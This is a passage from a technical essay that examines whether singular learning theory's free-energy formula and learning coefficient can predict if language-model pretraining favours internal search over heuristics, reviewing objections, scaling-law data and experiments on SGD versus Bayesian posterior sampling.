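The bias towards error-correction could favour either heuristics or internal search. Overlapping heuristics that vote on an answer resemble a program that runs several times and takes the majority result. Murfet suggests that the "backup head" in transformers, an attention component that takes over when another is disabled, may be an example of error-correction. But he also suggests that a reinforcement-learning policy could get error-correction by taking effective control of its environment, which would allow the policy itself to be simpler. He sees this as a possible link between Bayesian simplicity and goal-directed behaviour.

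An agent that plans afresh after every move can recover from a wrong turn, so a parameter error that causes an occasional wrong turn does little harm to its performance. This seems to be the best argument for search having a low λ, but it depends largely on feedback, which heuristics can use too. An agent that follows the left-hand wall of a maze also reacts to its current position. And in ordinary language-model pretraining, the next training token comes from the corpus whatever the model predicted, so the model can't repair an earlier mistake by acting on its surroundings.

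### Skalse's objection

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that λ has no necessary connection with simplicity. His example is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials up to degree four. The constant is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, the coefficient of x² is a product of three, and so on. He fits the model to the single point (1, 1) and states that x⁴ has the lowest λ of the natural solutions, although it is not intuitively the simplest. Murfet restated the objection more generally as the claim that, for some model, the zero function has a higher λ than x² despite being intuitively simpler. Skalse accepted this as a fair version of his argument.

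The polynomial model doesn't behave as Skalse describes. Once there are enough data to determine the polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, whether or not its true value is zero, so every polynomial in the model has λ = 5/2. The polynomials differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for the zero function, 9 for x² and 7 for x⁴. The higher multiplicity slightly favours the simpler ones.

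But the restated objection is correct, and one parameter is enough to show it. Take the model

f(x) = (1 − (1 − w)³) x².

At w = 0 this is the zero function. The coefficient is proportional to w near that point, so the loss is quadratic and λ = 1/2. At w = 1 the function is x². Near that point the coefficient is off by (1 − w)³, so the loss grows as the sixth power of the distance from w = 1 and λ = 1/6. If the coefficient were w, both functions would have λ = 1/2. Since λ depends on how an architecture implements a function, the intuitive simplicity of "try the moves and take the best" is no evidence about λ in a transformer.

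Murfet agreed that λ is relative to the model. On his reading, it measures how much it takes to refine parameters that are already almost right. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all, but he agreed that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. Skalse thinks that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he objects to treating this additional assumption as a consequence of the theorems.

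Other replies tried to supply the missing assumption. One pointed out that the polynomial model has the same symmetries everywhere in its parameter space, while a neural network gains extra symmetries where its function is simple. For instance, a ReLU network with one input computes a line made of straight pieces. When two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can move without changing the output. Another reply considered a four-neuron network learning from data produced by a three-neuron network, where the spare neuron leaves extra parameters free to vary.

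These replies make it plausible that λ roughly tracks how much of a network a function uses. That would favour search if a planner needed fewer neurons than the heuristics, which again depends on the number of tasks and on how much the heuristics share.

### What would have to be computed

Nobody can yet calculate λ exactly for a realistic planner. The standard method is to change variables until the loss is locally a product of powers, such as w₁²w₂⁴, and then compute λ from the exponents and the volume distortion that the change introduces. Lin found that his statistical problems were too big for the software available in 2010. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) deals with two dimensions. A planner inside a transformer would probably have thousands of parameters.

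A numerical comparison is more realistic. It needs two networks with the same architecture and nearly identical outputs on the same training distribution, one shown to search and the other shown to rely on heuristics. Researchers could train such networks or write the weights by hand, though handwritten weights may sit at an unusually fragile point of their region and give too high a λ. They would then estimate λ for both with the same sampler settings, because Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on those settings.

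Measuring λ once for the planner and once for the heuristics would show which is lower for one task distribution. Repeating the measurement while varying M and the depth of the search would be more useful. The heuristics' λ should rise linearly with M if they are separate, and less steeply if they share features. For a planner with one criterion, λ should barely change with M. The measured slopes would show whether the lines cross, and at what M.

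The loss tolerance matters too. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring the exponent at a finite tolerance,

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε,

instead of letting ε go to zero. They illustrate this with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c = 0.01, the two terms are equal when the loss is 2 × 10⁻⁸. Well above that, the quartic term dominates and λ(ε) is about 1/4. Well below it, the quadratic term dominates and λ(ε) is 1/2. A posterior with a million samples and one with ten billion would therefore have different effective exponents for the same network.

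The online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that almost any small approximation error destroys a non-trivial singularity. This is likely to matter in practice because trained circuits are rarely exact. The exact λ of an idealized planner may therefore be wrong for the approximate planner that training produces, so the comparison should use a tolerance near 1/n for the n of interest.

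Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest replacing the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's. This loss is at its minimum at the network's own parameters even if training stopped early. It also rises when a parameter change swaps one mistake for another, which can leave the training loss unchanged. The resulting λ is at least as high as the training loss's λ. Since the posterior depends on the training loss, a study would need both values.

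Existing measurements compare general with memorizing transformers, or one reinforcement-learning policy with another. None appears to compare a verified planner with heuristics that produce the same outputs, so even the sign of Δλ for search is unknown.

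## Whether the expansion holds in language-model pretraining

Measuring λ for a planner and for the heuristics it might replace would tell us little about which of them pretraining favours unless Watanabe's formula is accurate at the model size and amount of text used in pretraining. The formula is a theorem about the limit where the number of samples n grows without bound while the model and the data distribution stay fixed. Urdshals and colleagues list sufficient conditions for it, and pretraining breaks several of them.

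| Condition | In pretraining |
|---|---|
| Independent samples | False for tokens, roughly true for shuffled stretches of text |
| One fixed data distribution | False when the developer changes the data mixture |
| Loss is an analytic function of the parameters | True for smooth networks, false for some large ones |
| Relatively finite variance | Unknown |
| Expansion around a local minimum | False for weights that are still improving |
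| n goes to infinity with the model fixed | The model is fixed within a run, but n may not be large enough |

A function is analytic if a power series reproduces it near every point. Transformers with smooth activation functions are analytic, but those with ReLU units are not, because ReLU has a kink. A mixture of experts violates the condition more severely. Its router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny change in the router's weights can swap one sub-network for another and make the output jump. Such a network still has a free energy, but the theorem doesn't give its expansion.

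The variance condition requires the average of f² to be at most a constant times the average of f, where f is the extra loss that a parameter setting w has on one sample compared with the best setting w*. This fails when two settings tie for best on average but make different predictions. Suppose a model of a fair coin can only set the probability of heads to at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The values 0.4 and 0.6 fit equally well on average, but each flip favours one of them by about 0.41 nats. After a million flips, the typical gap between their total losses is about 400 nats. The gap grows with the square root of n, so it eventually exceeds any term in log n. The condition holds automatically if the network can represent the true distribution exactly, which no language model can do for human text. The condition is more plausible within one solution, where the networks compute much the same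 thing, than between two solutions. Nobody appears to have checked it for a transformer.

Developers usually stop training when the budget runs out, while the loss is still falling. If another point in the same region has a loss 0.001 nats per token lower than the final weights, it fits 10¹³ tokens better by 10¹⁰ nats. An expansion around the final weights would then misjudge the region's free energy by at least that much. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, don't expect trained language models to sit at a local minimum of the expected loss, and they find it surprising that estimates of λ for such models behave sensibly.

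### Tokens, documents and training time

Two open-weight mixture-of-experts models from 2025 give an idea of the scale. Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, with 1.04 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion.

Tokens are a poor choice of sample because each depends heavily on those before it. Urdshals and colleagues treat each stretch of text that fills the model's context window as one sample. With windows of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3 has about 8.8 billion samples and Kimi K2 about 3.8 billion, so Kimi K2 has about 275 parameters per sample. Documents are perhaps a more natural unit, since unrelated documents are nearly independent. Developers cut long documents into several windows and pack short ones together, so windows are not quite independent.

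The free energy depends only on the prior and the total loss, so it is the same whether n counts tokens or 4,096-token windows. Counting windows divides n by 4,096 and multiplies the loss per sample by the same number. Rescaling the loss doesn't change the exponent in the volume law, so λ stays the same. But λ log n falls by 8.3λ, and the constant term rises by the same amount. Two solutions with different λ that have equal constants when n counts tokens therefore have unequal constants when n counts windows. Any crossover calculated by assuming equal constants depends on which unit n counts.

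Changes in the data mixture are harder to handle because the expansion assumes a fixed distribution. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and then on long documents. Each stage has its own loss surface, and λ can differ between them. Treating the whole corpus as one mixture restores a fixed distribution but discards the order of the data. Developers save some of their best text for last because the order affects the trained network, even though the posterior is the same for any order. The token count also overstates the number of independent samples, because some passages are repeated or reworded.

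In one respect, pretraining fits the theory better than older practice did. A researcher who takes a million gradient steps over the same 10,000 samples has n = 10,000 throughout, so the free energy formula can't explain anything that changes along the way. Pretraining mostly goes through its data once. After t steps with k samples in each batch, the network has seen n = tk samples, so a change during training happens at a definite n. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a summary of three papers, likewise treats training time as proportional to the amount of data in this setting. Because n grows during pretraining, it is more natural to explain changes over training by a Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity, as Carroll and colleagues did.

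The correspondence n = tk equates only two counts, and does not establish whether a network's weights at step t resemble a draw from the posterior at n. The posterior counts the first and last samples equally, while a network trained in one pass processed the first sample trillions of tokens ago, when its weights and perhaps its step size were different.

### The size of the constant term

Asymptotic arguments drop the constant because λ log n eventually outgrows it. One parameter is enough to see how slowly this happens. Let its best value be w*, let the loss near w* rise as κ(w − w*)²/2, and let the prior be a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation σ. For large n, the parameter contributes approximately

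½ log n + ½ log(κσ²) + w*²/(2σ²)

to the free energy. Only the ½ log n depends on the amount of data. At Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens it is 15.2. If κσ² is 10⁻¹⁰, so that the loss barely responds to the parameter, the curvature term is −11.5 and cancels three quarters of it. For a trillion such parameters, λ log n is about 1.5 × 10¹³ nats and the curvature part of the constant is about −1.2 × 10¹³. For λ log n to be ten times as large as that part of the constant, n would have to reach 10¹⁰⁰.

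If κσ² is 10⁻¹⁴, the approximation breaks down. It gives −0.9 for the terms other than the prior penalty, although these can't be negative. Their exact value is ½ log(1 + nκσ²), or about 0.07. The data have hardly narrowed down this parameter, and its λ of 1/2 won't be visible until n is much larger.

The constants affect the choice between search and heuristics only through their difference, Δc, so anything the two solutions share cancels. But the solutions may use different parameters, with different curvatures and distances from the centre of the prior. If so, Δc can grow with the number of parameters involved, just as Δλ does. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* summarizes a theorem that regions with low λ eventually outweigh the prior and everything else, but in a network with a trillion parameters, that may take more data than anyone will ever have.

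### Free energy as accumulated prediction loss

We can test the formula against ordinary loss curves because the free energy is also a sum of prediction losses. For the whole parameter space, Zₙ is the probability that a Bayesian learner assigns to the entire data set before seeing any of it. This is the product of the probabilities the learner assigns to each sample given the samples before it. Fₙ is the negative logarithm of that product, so it equals the learner's total loss when it predicts each sample from the earlier ones. For a single region, the learner uses only the networks in that region, and Fₙ also includes the negative logarithm of the region's prior weight.

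Engineers can compute the corresponding sum for a network trained by gradient descent. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses it to measure how much structure a network has learned from data. A sender encodes each new sample with the current network and then trains the network on it. A receiver decodes the sample and repeats the same training step, so both always have the same network. The total message length is the sum of the losses on these samples. The area between the loss curve and its final level is a rough estimate of the information stored in the weights.

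The expected loss on the next sample is the amount by which the expected free energy grows. Since log(n + 1) − log n is about 1/n, Watanabe's formula gives

expected loss = L(w*) + λ/n,

where L(w*) is now the expected loss at the best parameters. As Urdshals and colleagues note, λ/n is the leading term of the generalization error in Bayesian learning. Ten times as much data should therefore leave a tenth of the excess loss.

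Measured language-model losses fall much more slowly. The excess typically follows a power law, B n^(−b), with b well below 1. In their 2022 paper on the Chinchilla language model, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted B = 411 and b = 0.28, with n in tokens and loss in nats. Epoch AI reanalysed the same data in 2024 and obtained B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* derives b = 1/3. With these exponents, ten times as much data leaves between 43% and 52% of the excess.

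Both fits have a separate term for model size that stays constant within a run, so B n^(−b) is the excess loss over what the same model would achieve with unlimited data, which should equal λ/n. Multiplying it by n gives an effective coefficient, B n^(1−b), which is also the slope of the accumulated excess loss plotted against log n. This coefficient is the same whether n counts tokens or windows. If the formula's leading terms described the run, the coefficient would be constant and equal to λ, which is at most half the number of parameters.

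| Model | Half the parameter count | Effective coefficient, 2022 fit | Effective coefficient, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 35 billion | 228 billion | 105 billion |
| Qwen3 (235 billion, 36 trillion) | 118 billion | 2,370 billion | 825 billion |
| Kimi K2 (1,040 billion, 15.5 trillion) | 520 billion | 1,290 billion | 484 billion |

The effective coefficient exceeds the ceiling in every case except Kimi K2 with the 2024 fit, where it is 93% of the ceiling. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their scaling law to smaller models that were not mixtures of experts, so the rows for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 are long extrapolations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, warns that such laws are local fits whose slope can change from one regime to another. The argument does not depend on the ceiling, however, because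 λ is supposed to be constant, and a tenfold increase in data multiplies the effective coefficient by about 5.2 on the 2022 fit and about 4.3 on the 2024 fit.

A related measure gives smaller numbers. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) defines a learning capacity,

C = −n² dU/dn,

where U is the test loss. If the excess is λ/n, C equals λ. For a power law, C is b times the effective coefficient in the table, so it is only about a third as large. *Learning Capacity* (2023) interprets it as the effective dimensionality of a model at a given sample size. It puts Kimi K2 below its ceiling on both fits but leaves Chinchilla and Qwen3 above theirs, and it grows with data at the same rate. The disagreement between the two measures is informative too, because they would coincide if the excess fell as 1/n.

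### What the mismatch means

A coefficient above the ceiling is consistent with Bayesian statistics. If the best value in the one-parameter example lies four prior standard deviations from zero, the parameter adds about 2.25 to the slope when the data first begin to determine it, and its contribution later settles at 1/2. The coefficient for a learner with many such parameters can therefore exceed half the parameter count for a while. A network trained by gradient descent may also learn less from each sample than a Bayesian learner would, which raises its excess loss and inflates the coefficient.

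In either case, a single λ doesn't describe the run. The excess losses for Kimi K2 add up to between 0.8 and 1.8 trillion nats, only 5% to 11% of the roughly 16 trillion there would be if λ were at its ceiling and the constant were zero. Yet the slope of the accumulated excess against log n is already close to λ's ceiling or above it. The curve is still bending steeply upwards, whereas Watanabe's formula predicts something close to a straight line.

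One explanation is that training is still passing from one solution to the next. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, and that the network learns the most frequently useful pieces first. If the k-th piece is useful on a fraction of samples proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then the excess loss that remains after the network has learned the first K pieces is proportional to K^(−α).

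The free energy formula can give the order in which a model learns the pieces. If each piece saves the same loss whenever it is used and adds the same amount to λ, the posterior favours adding a piece once its total saving over n samples exceeds the amount it adds to λ log n. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of pieces the posterior favours then grows as n^(1/(1+α)), and the excess loss falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). This is always slower than 1/n, and for α = 0.39 the loss falls as n^(−0.28). Watanabe's formula could hold for every solution in the sequence even if none lasts long enough for the loss to fall as 1/n.

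There is some evidence that the smooth loss curve of language-model pretraining is made up of many separate steps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies follow a power law roughly consistent with the measured scaling exponent. But the shape of the loss curve is itself weak evidence for steps, because steps could produce many other shapes too. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) shows, in a simplified model that learns each feature almost instantaneously, that they can add up to any steadily falling curve, including a power law.

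A power law can also arise without any switching. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) studies kernel regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of fixed functions. With the usual penalty on large weights, its loss has one minimum, so it can't switch between solutions. Its excess loss still falls as a power law with exponent 2s/(2s + ρ), where s measures the smoothness of the target and ρ the redundancy of the data's representation. With s = ρ = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3. As n grows, the data gradually determine more of the weights, which is enough to keep the exponent below 1.

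Some researchers attribute the power law to the training process. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), most explanations trace it to power laws in the data, but a newer group derives it from generic mechanisms that are largely independent of the data. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, for instance, derives the exponent of 1/3 from the slow convergence of the softmax output layer (which turns scores into probabilities) when the next token is nearly certain. If that is right, much of the excess loss reflects slow optimization and is little evidence about the volume of parameter space, since the network could stay within one solution throughout training.

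The scaling laws therefore show that pretraining has not reached the regime in which the loss falls as λ/n. The claim about search requires the network to switch mechanisms, but the scaling laws don't distinguish switching from refining one mechanism or just converging slowly.

### A coefficient that depends on resolution

The natural fix is to let λ vary with how finely the data can distinguish one network from another. Chen and Murfet develop a version of this for language models. They take a table of the probabilities of each continuation given each context and break it into patterns they call modes. Each mode has a strength and links a group of contexts to a group of continuations. In the Pile, a large text corpus, one strong mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". Dropping the weak modes leaves a simplified data distribution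 that keeps the main patterns of the language but loses rare details.

They then prove that sampling can't always distinguish the two distributions. If the network's gradients and log probabilities barely depend on the weak modes, estimates of λ are nearly the same for the simplified and real distributions. This may explain why the estimates are stable when the weights are not at a minimum. The weights may be close to a minimum of the loss on the modes the network has learned, even if the loss on the rest is still falling.

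The estimator's inverse temperature, β, controls which modes affect the estimate. Lowering β lets the parameters move further, and only strong modes then affect the estimate. Raising it brings in weaker modes, such as rarer word pairs.

The theorem has demanding conditions. With the settings Chen and Murfet report for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the curvature of the loss must stay below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and their best comparison was an image network with 270,000 parameters, whose largest estimated curvature was 150. The result also concerns what the estimator can detect, and doesn't show that the estimate at a given β is the slope of the free energy at a corresponding n.

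*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* studies that slope more directly, in a two-layer network with 256 parameters that learns to output zero. The loss again splits into modes, which are polynomials of increasing degree, and their influence falls so quickly that only the first few can be detected from n samples. The measured coefficient grows roughly as (log n)², so the complexity part of the free energy grows roughly as (log n)³. In the discussion below the essay, its author accepted that his limiting value of 64 was wrong, but maintained that the coefficient would not reach the true value with any realistic amount of data. He added that Chen and Murfet simplify the data and still describe the result by its geometry, so he thinks their paper leaves this problem unsolved. He accepts in the essay that singularities do determine the coefficient in some highly symmetric models and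 in models with around 20 parameters. Chen and colleagues tested the crossover formula on a network with six inputs, which is much closer to those cases than to a language model.

If λ varies with n, the crossover predictions change, though some of them survive. The posterior still prefers the solution with the lower free energy, since that follows from the definition and needs no expansion. A fixed difference in loss also still wins in the end, provided the difference in complexity grows more slowly than n. Suppose that search has the lower loss, by |ΔL| per sample, and that its extra complexity costs K n^(1−b) nats in total. The crossover is then at

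n* = (K/|ΔL|)^(1/b).

With a fixed λ, halving the difference in loss roughly doubles n*. Here it multiplies n* by about 12 if b is 0.28 and by nearly 7 if b is 0.366. This makes forecasts of when a switch would happen much less reliable.

Complexity can also matter more at frontier scale than a fixed λ suggested. If two versions of Kimi K2 differed by 1% in total complexity, the difference would offset a loss gap of 0.0005 to 0.0012 nats per token. An advantage of a million in a fixed λ would offset only about two millionths of a nat per token. However, most of the total complexity presumably comes from facts and vocabulary that a network needs whether or not it searches, so search and heuristics may differ by far less than 1%.

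The prediction of a single crossover doesn't hold when the coefficients vary with the sample size n. With fixed coefficients, once a solution with lower loss and higher λ is ahead, more data can't reverse its lead. With varying coefficients, the posterior could switch between the solutions several times before the difference in loss dominates. The rule that the posterior favours the lower λ when losses are equal can also fail. For example, the effective exponent of the loss c²w² + w⁴ rises from about 1/4 to about 1/2 as n grows, so this loss is more degenerate than a rival with a constant exponent of 1/3 when n is small, but less degenerate when n is large.

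Current estimates for language models are much too coarse to compare a planner with a set of heuristics, because that comparison needs a loss tolerance near 1/n. For a billion context windows, the standard choice of β = 1/log n makes nβ about 48 million, but Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 for their language models. At that setting, an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by an average of 3.3 nats per token across the sampled parameters, which is enough to ruin a language model's predictions. A mechanism's degeneracy under such large perturbations may be a poor guide to whether the posterior prefers it after trillions of tokens.

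## Whether gradient training follows the Bayesian preference

Even if the free energy of search falls below that of the heuristics at some number of samples, a trained network may not switch to search. New data can shift the posterior's weight between regions of parameter space however far apart they are, but SGD has to move between them in small steps that mostly lower the loss. If every route from the heuristics to search first raises the loss, SGD may stay with the heuristics indefinitely.

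Even algorithms that sample the posterior have this difficulty if they move locally. Langevin dynamics, for example, adds noise to gradient steps so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. With n samples, the time it takes to cross a barrier where the loss is higher by h per sample grows roughly as exp(nh). If h = 0.001 and n = 100,000, that factor is e¹⁰⁰. More data can therefore strengthen the Bayesian preference for search and also make search harder to reach. The noise in SGD depends on the step size and batch size instead of n, so it needn't shrink as the data grow, but SGD isn't guaranteed to visit regions in proportion to their posterior probability.

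### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues proposed a link between the two processes, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It states that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the jump has an antecedent, which is a switch in the posterior's preference from the first solution to the second at some sample size.

The hypothesis doesn't imply its converse, that every crossover produces a jump in training, and Chen and colleagues say explicitly that some crossovers may not. But the claim about search is an inference from a crossover in the posterior to a change in the trained network, so it depends on the converse and could fail even if the hypothesis is true of every network.

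The hypothesis rules out a switch from heuristics to search when search has the lower loss, the lower λ and a constant that is no worse, because there is then no crossover. A network that made this switch would refute the hypothesis, even though it would be moving to the solution that the posterior prefers.

### Polygons in a small autoencoder

Chen and colleagues tested the hypothesis on their six-input network, whose posterior shifts from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. The network's 18 parameters are two coordinates for each input's arrow and a bias for each output. Each training example has one non-zero input, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network is trained to reproduce the example.

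Besides the pentagon and the hexagon, there are squares, which represent only four inputs. A positive bias for an input that a square or pentagon doesn't represent can lower the loss by making the output for that input always equal the input's average value, 1/12. For the pentagon, this raises λ by 1.5 because it fixes three parameters that were previously free.

In one set of SGD runs, the researchers started the network near a square and trained it for 4,500 passes over 1,000 samples. They chose this start to make jumps easier to see, but fewer than ten of the 30 runs made one. In another set, they started 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at n = 100. The loss stayed level for long periods, at values that matched the known solutions, then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ rose at each drop.

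They recorded eight kinds of jump. Their free energy calculations supported an antecedent for six and were inconclusive for the other two, whose crossovers would have been at very small n. The table shows two of the jumps, along with the change from pentagon to hexagon. The crossover near 1,600 follows from their reported losses, λ values and prior terms.

| Change | Fall in loss | Rise in λ | Posterior crossover | Seen in SGD runs |
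|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one positive bias to pentagon | 0.035 | 2 | n = 380 | Yes |
| Pentagon to pentagon with one positive bias | 0.007 | 1.5 | n ≈ 1,600 | Yes |
| Pentagon to hexagon | 0.021 | 1.5 | n = 601 | No |

The SGD runs all used 1,000 samples, so the posterior they should be compared with did not change during training. At that sample size, the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 in favour of the hexagon over the pentagon, but no run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. It also favours the plain pentagon over the pentagon with a positive bias by about 30 to 1, yet SGD moved from the plain pentagon to the one with the bias. In both cases, the posterior's preference at that sample size predicted poorly what training did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the hexagon may be too far away or behind too high a barrier, or that the jump to it may be very unlikely at each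 step.

The experiment supports the hypothesis as stated, since each jump has a crossover at some n, though not necessarily the n used in training. But the support is fairly weak, because solutions with lower loss generally have higher λ in this network, so almost any procedure that reduces the loss would produce the same pattern.

Later work distinguishes more carefully between sample size and training time. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) uses λ to rank solutions on a fixed data set and studies separately, by experiment, when SGD moves between them. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extends the Bayesian theory to reinforcement learning and predicts a similar order, from simple policies to complex ones. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026)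 derives a Bayesian theory of how a transformer learns to copy earlier tokens and checks it by training networks with Langevin dynamics. Agreement with these networks confirms the theory of the posterior, but ordinary SGD could still behave differently.

### An attempt to predict when training switches

A theory of training would need to predict when a network jumps from one solution to another, as well as which solutions the jump connects. In chemistry, the Arrhenius equation gives the rate of a reaction, which falls exponentially with the height of the energy barrier between the starting materials and the products. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) compares grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later starts to generalize, to a chemical reaction driven by entropy.

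Lakkapragada (2025) tested a version of the law in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. The hypothesis was that the number of training steps between memorizing and generalizing grows exponentially with the fall in free energy between the two networks. Lakkapragada estimated the free energy from the training loss and λ, without the constant term.

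The main experiment trained 500 small networks to add two numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. Only 168 grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the delay tended to fall as the difference in free energy rose, which Lakkapragada counts as agreement, but this trend explained little of the variation. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that did not grok. Some of them might have done so with longer training, and excluding the longest delays can distort the slope.

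The direction of the result is also unclear. Lakkapragada defines the difference as the earlier free energy minus the later one, but states it is negative, which would mean free energy rose. With the equation as written, the slope should be positive. If the plot instead shows the later value minus the earlier one, the negative slope means larger falls in free energy took longer.

A second experiment used 60 runs of the autoencoder that Chen and colleagues studied. The slope was positive with one method of detecting jumps and negative with a cruder one, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

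Arrhenius's law depends on the barrier between two states, and neither experiment measured one. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature and pressure, but the barrier is too high for it to turn into graphite on any practical timescale. Similarly, we could learn from the free energies of heuristics and search which has the higher posterior probability, but not how many steps training would take to get from one to the other. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating such barriers as future work.

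### Do SGD's endpoints resemble posterior samples?

SGD could arrive at the same networks as sampling from the posterior, even if it finds them by a different process. The most direct way to check is to draw random networks until one fits the training data, then compare it with a trained one. This is infeasible for large networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that the chance of drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a very small language model, is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

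In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) avoided the problem for image classifiers whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the possible networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. They then used these estimates to find the test accuracy of a typical network that classifies every training image correctly. The results below are for their base model, with about 76,000 parameters, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

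| Training images | Digits: random network | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random network | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's advantage shrinks as the data grow, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that volume matters more, and the optimizer less, with more data. If this trend continued to much larger scales, it would favour the claim about search. But the trend is less regular than it appears in the table. With SGD on small batches, the accuracy gap widened slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of their six comparisons. On digits, the gap shrinks partly because both accuracies approach 100%. The random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, this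 ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

The work also helps reconcile two earlier results. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that SGD generalized better than randomly drawn networks, but they used at most 32 training samples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used more data and found that typical networks with low training loss generally generalized better than those SGD reached. This result is often read as support for the view that volume explains generalization, but it is also evidence that SGD doesn't sample by volume, since a sampler that did would have done as well as the typical network.

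*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that SGD resembles posterior sampling. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which λ describes how much space there is and another quantity describes how much of it SGD can reach. Within a region where λ is roughly constant, the paper derives a long-run distribution that is a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power that depends on how accessible the region is.

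To test this, they trained many identical small networks to separate two crescents of points, and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD's solutions were distributed differently across the clusters than an approximate posterior sample, but after the correction the two distributions agreed almost exactly. They chose the correction's length scale by comparing the theory with SGD's actual distribution, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. They also drew the posterior sample with Langevin dynamics, which moves locally and may get stuck in the same places as SGD.

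Their measurements on larger networks suggest that SGD may move very little late in training. In ordinary diffusion, the distance travelled grows as the square root of time, an exponent of 0.5. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they fitted an exponent of 0.004, so a thousand times as many steps would increase the distance by only about 3%. A language model with 33 million parameters had an exponent of 0.49, close to ordinary diffusion, though the two were trained differently. The theory assumes that SGD settles into an approximate steady state, and it doesn't fully cover Adam, the type of optimizer commonly used to train language models.

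Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample from the posterior. They prefer the weaker hypothesis that the chance of ending in a low-loss region depends on the prior volume of its basin, meaning all the starting points from which training flows into it. This hypothesis could give a different answer about search than the free energy formula does, because a planner might occupy a large volume at low loss even if few random starting points lead to it.

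*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) also proves that the two methods can differ. It studies networks that multiply several matrices together to recover a hidden matrix from partial measurements. As the matrices get wider, a randomly drawn network that fits the measurements becomes no better than chance on new ones, although gradient descent is known to generalize well. With more layers and suitable scaling, the random network's generalization becomes perfect. Language models are both wide and deep, so the theorems don't settle which effect would dominate in them.

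Other theoretical work examines whether training can reach the best solution. These studies often use a "teacher" network to label the data and a "student" network that learns from the labels. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reports simulations in which the solution that recovers the teacher's weights dominates the posterior but is hard for algorithms to find. In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), Adam stops at a poorer solution as the problem gets larger, while a posterior sampler gets further but can stall with only the first layer partly recovered. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a similar delay in grokking, where the optimizer AdamW stays for a long time among networks that generalize poorly, although networks that generalize well are accessible and more numerous.

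For some random problems, SGD and a broad class of other algorithms provably can't find a near-optimal solution. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reviews cases in which this happens because the near-optimal solutions form clusters that are smaller than the distances between them. Nobody appears to have shown that near-optimal solutions in language-model training are clustered this way. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) identifies conditions under which gradient descent matches the Bayesian prediction well.

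### A gradual path to search

Even if the posterior strongly favours search, SGD can reach it only by a route along which the loss keeps falling, or rises by no more than SGD's noise can overcome. Such a route is difficult to find because the parts of search depend on one another. A network gains little from proposing moves if it can't score them, and a procedure for picking the best-scoring move is useless without scores.

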